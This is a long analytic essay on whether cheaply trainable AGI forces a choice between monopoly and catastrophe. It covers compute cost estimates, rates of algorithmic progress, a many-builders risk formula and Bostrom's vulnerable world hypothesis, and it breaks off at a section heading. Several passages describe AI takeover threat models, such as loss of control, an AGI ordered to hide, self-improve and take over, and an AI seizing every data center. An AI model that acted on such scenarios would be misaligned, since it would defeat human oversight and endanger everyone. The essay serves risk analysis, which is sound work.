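# Does cheaply trainable general AI force a choice between monopoly and catastrophe?

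## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a person can, including long projects without human help. Some researchers expect the cost of training one to fall until tens of thousands of people, firms and governments could each make their own. If even a few of those AGIs could devastate the world, someone would have to stop people from building dangerous ones, and some writers argue that only a power far stronger than all its rivals combined could do that reliably. On this view, either one company, state, coalition or AI decides who may build AGI, or a catastrophe eventually follows. Critics reply that such a power would itself be a catastrophe, or that there are other ways to prevent one.

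The dispute matters well before anyone trains an AGI cheaply. People who think the choice is forced have a reason to favor a race to be first or worldwide surveillance, and both look reckless to people who disagree.

### The terms

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) illustrates the high bar for AGI with an AI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. A superintelligence is an AI much better and faster than people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on this subject often move from AGI to superintelligence with little notice, because many of them expect one to follow soon after the other.

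Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). By an estimate Byrnes cites, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which only a few large firms could manage when OpenAI released it in 2023. A builder is any person, group, firm or state able to train its own AGI. There can be more builders if training an AGI takes less compute.

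In this debate, monopoly is a political term, meaning that one company, state, coalition or AI can stop everyone else from building AGI, and does. A firm that outsells every competitor has no monopoly in this sense as long as its competitors can go on building. An AI could become the monopolist because its makers gave it that role, or through loss of control, which means that it pursues aims its builders did not intend and they can no longer stop it.

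Enforcing a monopoly takes power, and enough power is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could defeat or co-opt all rivals together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert statements, describes it as overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The holder might use this advantage once or never. Byrnes imagines an AI with such an advantage that hacks into every data center on Earth, secures or destroys the chips, and then deletes itself, after which nobody rules the world.

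In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. An AGI monopoly might not be a singleton, because a state could have the power to shut down every foreign AI project but not to tax foreigners or redraw their borders. "Enforcer" is the neutral word for whoever prevents others from building AGI, whether a dominant power, a coalition or a treaty body.

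The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. The term comes from the study of war between states, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave its classic definition in 1978. In his account, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separated two questions that the term covers. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack. When the offense has the advantage, even a state that wants only to be left alone cannot make itself safer without threatening its neighbors.

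Writers on AI have borrowed the term for a different kind of contest, in which the attacker may be a lone builder who needs only to destroy, not to conquer. Jervis's question about budgets still applies, but the defender now has to pay for protection everywhere and against every builder, while the attacker pays for one attempt.

### The argument in steps

1. Training an AGI becomes cheap enough that many builders can do it.
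2. Among many builders, some will sooner or later cause a disaster, by intent or by loss of control.
3. Defense cannot stop every such attempt, so someone must prevent dangerous AGIs from coming into existence at all.
4. Only a holder of a decisive strategic advantage can prevent them all.
5. So the choice is between monopoly and catastrophe.

Step 1 is a forecast about engineering. Step 2 is a claim about large numbers of people and machines, and it depends heavily on how bad a "disaster" has to be. Every society lives with murders and industrial accidents that policing and inspection don't fully prevent. The argument therefore works only if the harm is so large that the world couldn't absorb one instance, or a few. Step 3 depends on the same assumption, because a defense that lets through one attack in a thousand is excellent against burglary but useless if a single attack can kill billions.

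The argument depends on the word "only" in step 4. Someone could grant that defense fails and that prevention is necessary, and still think that a treaty among states of roughly equal strength could prevent catastrophe. The argument also requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24 percent. The premises are probably not independent, because cheaper training means more builders to defend against and to police. A person convinced of step 1 therefore has some reason to think the others more likely.

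The argument also has a sixth step, often left unstated by its proponents, that a monopoly is not itself a catastrophe. Without it, steps 1 to 5 could all be true without giving anyone a reason to want a monopoly, since the choice would be between two disasters. Bostrom recognized this difficulty in 2005. When a single state adopts ruinous policies, other states can overtake or invade it, and its people can leave or copy a better-run neighbor. Under a bad singleton, none of these remedies exists. A weaker version of the sixth step would be enough: that a monopoly is less likely to end in catastrophe than a world of many builders, or would end in a milder one. But this version requires a comparison of risks, which is much harder to establish than one would expect from the word "choice".

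### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

The steps of the argument come from different sources. In his note on singletons, Bostrom remarked that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to prevent others from catching up. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of a pivotal act, a single deliberate use of advanced AI that ends the danger from other AI projects. His example, in a passage that *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes and disputes, is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. The term once covered catastrophes as well. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Pivotal act*, its use for good events alone has been settled since late 2021. The premise of cheap training comes mainly from Byrnes, who guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant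 weapons?*, an essay on the spread of AI capabilities, argues for a milder form of the premise that requires no new kind of AI, because training costs fall steadily as algorithms improve.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019, gives the fullest statement of the argument's middle step, from widespread destructive power to extreme measures of prevention. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. A black ball, which nobody has drawn yet, would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

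Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, and making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are very difficult and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, and partly because of treaties, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and no group outside government is known to have had one.

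Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread it. If a government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. The authorities could then try to remove the ingredients. Banning metal would be impractical. They could ban glass and seize batteries, but shards would remain scattered across the landscape for years, and meanwhile extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would be destroying cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, and the state raids homes and executes on the spot anyone who possesses forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until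 society is too broken to make any more, but the knowledge survives, so the threat would return if society recovered.

From this he draws the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, roughly the present world order, has three features. First, states lack the surveillance and interception needed to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Second, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved. Third, motives vary as widely as they do now, so that many actors follow their own interest and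 a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom also defines how bad devastation must be: at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less. He set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted it to mark the point where the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He supposes that even people who value national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. Using the same threshold in step 2 of the AGI argument gives that step a definite meaning, which it otherwise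 lacks.

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a "Type-1" vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who could not be deterred from using it, makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause the worst outcome with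 a given technology, and for some technologies one is enough.

AGI fits the picture imperfectly. A bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, but a well-meaning builder can lose control of an AGI, so the danger comes from careless and hurried builders as well as malicious ones. Bostrom discusses the race to superintelligence under a different heading, where incentives lead powerful actors to impose risks on everyone. In that race, a leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone less careful. The optimist can also point out that well-behaved AGIs might protect people from bad ones, whereas a bomb is no protection against other bombs. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that they would fail in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them enough to let them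 act. The comparison with easy nukes does not help settle whether they would succeed.

The hypothesis also gives less support to step 4 than readers sometimes assume. Bostrom argues that making a vulnerable world safe in general would require extremely effective preventive policing within states and global governance strong enough to hold states to their agreements. In theory, either one superpower able to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency or powerful multilateral institutions could meet the second requirement. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether more surveillance and global governance would be good on balance.

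The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objected that Bostrom had looked harder for new benefits of stronger governance than for new dangers, and that policy built around extreme and unlikely cases tends to go badly. He also doubted the common belief that small groups are becoming steadily more destructive, because he had not seen a data series that showed it. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, whose comparison of weapons found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equally lethal per dollar. This is a fair challenge to treating rising individual destructiveness as an established trend. It counts for less against the AGI argument, which rests on a predicted break with the past, but that prediction needs support from facts about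 AI because history can't supply it.

### Who holds what

Yudkowsky thinks a monopoly is necessary, at least for as long as a pivotal act takes. The essay on offense-dominant weapons leans toward calling concentrated power both necessary and probably tolerable. A survey by Amadori and colleagues describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first actor to reach superintelligence to be able to stop all other AI programs. Some of these adherents want a coalition of democracies to get there first. Others see the monopoly as the worse danger. Some fear what its human holders would do, while adherents of the survey's "extinction doctrine" expect any builder of superintelligence, including the monopolist, to lose control of it. A third group denies that we must choose between monopoly and catastrophe. Some of them trust in defense or treaties, and others, like adherents of the survey's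 "replacement doctrine", expect AI neither to let one actor prevail over all others nor to cause human extinction. Byrnes is hard to place because he calls a decisive strategic advantage "definitely bad" but sees no way to avoid one, and allows that every option may be bad.

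## How cheap training would have to become

Training could become cheap in two ways. Someone could discover a learning algorithm that needs little computing power from the start, or developers could reach AGI by today's expensive methods and the price could fall afterwards. Byrnes expects the first. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as already on a smooth path to superintelligence, so they would naturally assume the second. The two routes differ in who could build AGI first and how long training it would stay expensive.

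### An algorithm like the brain's

Byrnes has in mind brain-like AGI, which would learn by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. He cites the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that such an algorithm exists. He describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, which start out more or less random and learn whatever their owner needs to know. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the small human genome, and evolution changed them little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design have developed farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have yet to find.

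Nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about its layers, but Byrnes points out that a programmer could turn a correct and complete theory into a simulation with human abilities, and nobody has come close to doing that. So the cortex is good evidence that a machine could learn this way, but it doesn't help much in predicting when one will. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years but admits he doesn't know.

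Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks most of the work lies in getting the new method to do anything impressive. He guesses that going from there to superintelligence would take zero to two calendar years and 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions of person-years assumed in the scenario *AI 2027*. His main reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models gain skills quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that a system able to reach human level this way could surpass it with a little more research and training time, and that its makers could also give it more neurons, run it faster and copy it. If they got stuck, they could consult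 some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

This matters for step 1 because governments would have time to see cheap AGI coming if it approached slowly. In Byrnes's account, the method would look like an obscure academic specialty until shortly before tens of thousands of people and organizations could use it.

### The brain as a guide to price

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known starting point for estimating how much compute such a method would need. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

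Thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain working at that rate for 30 years performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and could perform 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks. Fitting a 30-year education into two weeks would therefore take about 830 of these chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes cites a $73 training run that used eight H100s for three hours, which works out to about $3 per chip per hour. At that price, renting 830 chips for two weeks would cost about $840,000.

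That figure covers one successful run at peak speed, and real runs are much slower. It also assumes that a machine could learn as much from 30 years of experience as a person does, which no existing AI comes near doing. Carlsmith's estimates from the brain's known mechanisms run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which puts the cost between $8,400 and $84 million. He thought it less than 10 percent likely that the brain needs more than 10²¹ FLOP per second, but at that level a 30-year run would take 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than anyone has used to train a model.

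Byrnes's estimate is near the bottom of this range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave 75 percent odds that one high-end retail GPU of that January could run an AGI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He took 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound on the computation needed, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can perform. A reader objected that the card reaches such speeds only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers. The brain's signals are sparse, with most connections silent at any moment, and GPUs handle sparse computation much less efficiently.

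Running an AGI also takes less computation than training one. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, Byrnes's upper bound, 30 years of experience add up to about 10²³ FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 about 36 years and ten H100s about 110 days. Yet Byrnes expects training from scratch to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, probably on something like ten H100s, and thinks a single gaming card might need many months. To match these estimates, the true requirement has to be about an eighth of his upper bound with the H100s, and less than 1/36 of it if the gaming card is to finish within a year. Byrnes assumes that a machine could learn at least 100 times faster than a person, through faster and parallel processing and by avoiding human inefficiencies. But speed and parallelism don't reduce the total arithmetic, so the saving has to come from avoiding those inefficiencies, or from the brain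 doing much less computation than the bound allows.

His other reason is that learning methods already differ in how much they learn from a given amount of compute. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, followed a different scaling curve from LSTMs, an older type of network, in a 2020 study. Byrnes sees no reason why a new algorithm should follow either curve. This makes a low price possible, but we can't use it to estimate what that price would be.

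### Who would get there first

Byrnes answers four objections in *Foom & Doom 1*. The first is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but mentions wheels on suitcases, and the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians have not proved despite a million-dollar prize. The second is that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival method is ready. He disagrees but doesn't argue the point. The third is that a new method would be just another variety of machine learning. He replies that varieties can differ enormously in the compute they need and the dangers they bring. The fourth is that AI agents built on language models will discover the new method as part of a gradual automation of research. He doubts it, and adds that his worry is about the world after the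 discovery, whoever makes it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people will have an inefficient version of the new method before an efficient one, and will run it on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model. So he expects that more than a year before a gaming GPU can train a superintelligence, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doubts that a simple core means quick progress, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to develop it. Even AlphaZero, he estimates, would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

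In a note added to his post in July 2026, Byrnes refers readers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he argues that people overstate the long series of efficiency gains in language models. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm after the transformer have contributed perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. Much of the rest came from better data and from fitting the software to ever larger collections of chips. A method that needed little data and few chips would not need such a long series of improvements, so its clumsy phase could be short. Byrnes calls this kind of analogy weak evidence either way, and notes that he has never trained a language model himself.

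I find Greenblatt's objection persuasive about timing, since people with large clusters have every reason to try a promising method on them early.

But the objection suggests only that cheap training would come later, not that it is impossible. The delay would give the owners of large clusters a lead, and it would still be unclear what happens when that lead runs out.

### Where language models fit

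Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4 and about 40,000 times what ten H100 chips can perform in two weeks. At $3 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost around $420 million. If AGI comes from training runs this large, very few developers will be able to build it at first.

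Developers keep paying because the models keep improving. METR estimates how long a task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, pressed Byrnes on METR's measurements in early 2026, the figure had risen from half an hour to as much as 14 hours. By May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure.

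Byrnes told Liron that he had never had a strong view on how far language models would go, but would have underestimated them if forced to guess. He no longer says that they will plateau, because they can keep getting better at many things, as chess engines do. He now claims that they will never match a human brain on some dimensions, especially building new concepts on top of other new concepts over months and years. A language model keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training sets. It holds anything it works out afterwards in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. People invented language, science and a world economy without outside help. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box could do anything similar in thousands of years.

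The models have since produced new mathematical results. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes replies that mathematicians could understand these results with concepts they already had, whereas a student going from a first course to advanced number theory has to acquire a whole new set. In a comment there, he says that language models lack a certain human way of figuring things out, "not now and not ever", but concedes that he finds this hard to turn into concrete predictions. This weakens his case, because if any impressive result can count as a small step from what people already knew, it is hard to say which result would prove him wrong.

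But Step 1 doesn't depend on his being right about language models. If they do reach AGI, the question is how quickly the price of training falls.

### How fast the price falls

The most cited estimate of how fast training compute requirements fall comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a roughly threefold fall each year. Epoch AI has also published a figure of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead estimates how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. It gives a 60-fold fall per year, or 16-fold by a method less sensitive to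 extreme cases.

If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of years it needs to fall from one price to another is the logarithm of the ratio between the prices divided by the logarithm of *r*. The ratio between $1 billion and $10,000 is 100,000.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $1 billion to $1 million | Years from $1 billion to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 10.5 |
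| 6-fold | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

These numbers look more precise than they are. Ho and colleagues gave a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, so the fall to $10,000 could take anywhere from 3 to 30 years. The MIRI analysis forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Cheaper chips would shorten the times somewhat. If each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year, the 10.5 years become about 8.5.

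OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.5 per year, partly because hardware became cheaper. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would take more than 12 years to fall to $10,000. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a faster example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta had used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B.

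### Why these rates may not carry over to AGI

Nobody has trained an AGI, so there is no starting price to apply the rates to. The threefold figure is also limited to how well models predict text. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, acknowledged in its account of the research that the method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

A more serious problem is that many of the gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments on key innovations account for less than a factor of ten, and other innovations in the literature add less than another factor of ten. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the total came from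 innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

Byrnes gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. The standard method would record an extra tenfold improvement between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Someone who wants to shrink a $1 billion run to $10,000 needs gains that still hold at $10,000, and those gains were small in the experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, treating the finding as only weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

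A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the 60-fold rate depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. A model trained inefficiently is easier to match cheaply than one trained efficiently. Followers can also train on the outputs of stronger models, a technique called distillation, so their low costs depend partly on someone else having paid to train those models. Some savings also have a limit, since a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its capacity.

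If Byrnes is right, the rates are misleading in the other direction, because they understate how soon training could become cheap. A brain-like AGI would not rely on huge collections of human text, and cheap runs would let researchers test improvements quickly. Training might never be expensive enough for a gradual fall in price to matter.

### Cost, builders and what an enforcer could see

The table below lists three training prices and how many builders could afford each. The first two counts are rough guesses, and the third starts from Byrnes's figure of tens of thousands.

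| Cost of one training run | What it rents at $3 per chip-hour | Likely builders | What an enforcer could still monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | About 150,000 H100s for three months | Perhaps a few dozen companies and states | Data centers |
| $10 million | About 1,500 H100s for three months | Thousands of companies, universities, governments and rich individuals | Cloud customers and chip sales |
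| $10,000 | Ten H100s for two weeks | Tens of thousands, and more as the skills spread | Only know-how and private machines |

A cluster of 150,000 H100s draws about 200 megawatts and is very hard to hide. If training takes a cluster this large, a government could find every builder on its territory, and the compute limits in proposed treaties assume that it does. If training cost $10 million, nobody would need to build anything conspicuous. An enforcer could still require cloud companies to identify customers who rent more than a thousand chips, and keep records of large chip sales, but a determined builder might split the work among several providers or buy through intermediaries.

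Ten H100s draw about as much power as a home car charger. Byrnes calls hardware on this scale "all-but-impossible to track or govern", and says that knowing the location of every giant data center would then help only marginally. The enforcer would have to control knowledge instead. He thinks that is hopeless too, because the key research consists of small experiments that people publish freely. He recalls that when the United States restricted the export of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

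Cheap training alone would not lead to many builders, because each would also need the algorithm. If the group that discovers it keeps it secret, only that group can build the AI, however little a training run costs. Byrnes thinks that staying the only builder would take excellent secrecy and a long lead over everyone else, and that it would realistically slow events by months at best.

Hardware monitoring would stop working well before the price of a training run fell to $10,000, because a builder could use fewer chips for longer. The run based on Carlsmith's estimate takes about 280,000 chip-hours. Ten servers with eight chips each could finish it in five months, and a medium-sized company could keep them in an ordinary machine room. To catch that builder, an enforcer would have to track chips by the dozen. The argument that cheap training forces a choice between monopoly and catastrophe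 therefore starts to apply at about $1 million per run, if the method is widely known, and applies fully at $10,000. If the first AGI costs $1 billion to train, the price would fall to $1 million in two to six years at the published rates of decline. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the price would start below $1 million.

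## Why many builders would make disaster likely

Suppose training becomes cheap enough that 10,000 people, firms and governments can each build an AGI. Most of them would never do anything terrible with it. Step 2 of the argument is about the rest, and a short formula shows how the risks they pose combine.

### The many-builders formula

Let N be the number of builders and T the number of years. Let p be the chance that a given builder, in a given year, either launches a dangerous AGI on purpose or loses control of one, and let q be the chance that defense then fails to stop it. One builder causes a disaster in one year with probability pq, and avoids one with probability 1 − pq. If the builders' risks are independent, meaning that trouble at one makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that nobody causes a disaster in T years is (1 − pq) multiplied by itself NT times.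 When pq is small, this is almost exactly exp(−NpqT), so:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − exp(−N·p·q·T)

With 10,000 builders and 30 years, NT is 300,000 builder-years. Setting q to 1 assumes that defense never works, which the next section examines. The formula then gives a 95 percent chance of at least one disaster if p is one in 100,000, and a 3 percent chance if p is one in 10 million. These inputs are illustrations, and nobody has estimated them for AGI.

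| Yearly chance per builder (p) | 100 builders | 10,000 builders | 1,000,000 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos arrived at the same calculation while trying to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. He proposed that they die out once biotechnology lets many individuals end them. In his model, the median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of the number of people with that power and the yearly chance, p, that each uses it. For 10,000 builders, this comes to 7 years if p is one in 100,000, and 700 years if p is one in 10 million.

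The model holds N constant, although cheaper training would keep adding builders. Sotos calculates that a median survival of 600 years shrinks to about 190 if the number of dangerous actors grows by 1 percent a year. The model also stops at the first disaster. With p at one in 100,000, the expected number of disasters in 30 years is three. If civilization could recover from four disasters but not from a fifth, the chance of collapse would be 18 percent instead of 95. So the 95 percent figure applies only to disasters so large that a single one would cause collapse.

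### A number nobody has measured

Sotos used a p of one in 10 million in one of his 2017 examples, a value that also appears in an earlier model he cites. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he used one in a million and said even this was probably too low for molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilization. At that value, civilization's median remaining lifespan would be 231 years with 3,000 such people and 23 years with 30,000. He gives no data for either value of p. For 10,000 AGI builders over 30 years, the chance of disaster is 3 percent at the lower value and 26 percent at the higher one.

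We could not safely establish that p is low by waiting to see what happens. Under a standard statistical rule, after *n* trials without an event, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance per trial is below 3/*n*. Showing that p is below one in 100,000 would therefore take 300,000 builder-years without a disaster, which is the whole period in the example. If p were in fact one in 100,000, the world would have a 95 percent chance of disaster before the test was over. The nuclear record is much too short to help. Sotos counted only two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, as able to end civilization with nuclear weapons. Two leaders over 75 years make 150 leader-years, which rules out only yearly chances above about 2 percent per leader. We could learn more from near misses and small accidents, but we would have to work out how often a small accident turns into a large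 one.

The formula also depends only on the average of p across builders, and a few builders can dominate that average. If 9,999 builders pose no risk and one has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, the average is one in 100,000, and the chance of disaster within 30 years is again about 95 percent. Most of the disagreement about step 2 is therefore about how many unusual builders there would be and what would make them dangerous.

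### People who want mass destruction

Bostrom lists several motives that could put someone in the apocalyptic residual, the few people who can't be deterred: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. His argument depends on some of these people also having the means to cause a catastrophe.

At the one-in-a-million rate that he treats as a plausible minimum, there could easily be no builders in the residual. If builders were a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one belonged to it would be only 1 percent with 10,000 builders and 63 percent with a million. Malice of this kind would then be a weak basis for step 2 at the numbers Byrnes has in mind.

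Builders would not be a random sample of the population. People with the skills to train an AI mostly have careers and something to lose, which lowers the rate. But someone might learn to train an AI in order to do harm. Sotos mentions the extreme case of a person who acquires a technology to end civilization, for whom p is close to 1. When training is cheap and the method is public, the risk depends on how many of the world's 8,000 or more undeterrable people could become builders. If one in a hundred could, there would be about 80.

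Skeptics reply that very few people want mass destruction and that fewer still are competent to cause it. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them. Neither caused destruction near the scale at issue. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson quotes Sandberg's observation that heavier weapons require large support teams, which helps explain why lone attackers have not become much deadlier. The skeptics' objection is weaker for AGI than for bombs, because an AI that can carry out long projects without human help could act as the support team. Its owner would need to be competent only at training it and making it obey.

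Hanson also thought it might be very hard to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios that call for more governance against equally extreme and unlikely ones that call for less. He added that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gave the policy response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. His worry fully applies when p could be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, because the formula can then be used to support either more governance or less.

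There is also a larger group of people who want to win. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that researchers make AGIs that reliably follow their owners' orders, and that these AGIs then spread. In this scenario, an owner eventually tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the least scrupulous owners are likely to move first because others hesitate to risk mass death. The essay compares this to the nuclear standoff, which has had only nine participants so far, and allows that a handful of governments with superintelligences might survive for a while. If this is right, p rises with N because each new builder gives the others one more reason to strike early, and the total risk grows faster than the formula implies with a constant p.

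### Who the destroyers are

Bostrom writes little about what makes someone join the residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns against imagining the group as a fixed list of villains. Its membership changes, as it does among the richest 1 percent, so investigators should ask which experiences and traits lead someone to join.

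Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization if they could. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilization to invade Earth. Ćirković recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged. He expects some of these people to be easier to reach because they first opposed totalitarianism for moral reasons. He also describes a vicious circle in which heavier surveillance, introduced to stop such people, drifts toward totalitarianism and so produces more of them.

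This is a hypothesis illustrated by a novel. Ćirković cites scholars on the psychology of totalitarian regimes, but no study of people who attempted mass destruction. Even in the novel, the astrophysicist's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Still, the policy might be worth trying if p is small. In the 10,000-builder example, halving p from one in 10 million cuts the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.5 percent, while halving it from one in 100,000 only cuts the chance from 95 to 78 percent.

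### Reckless builders

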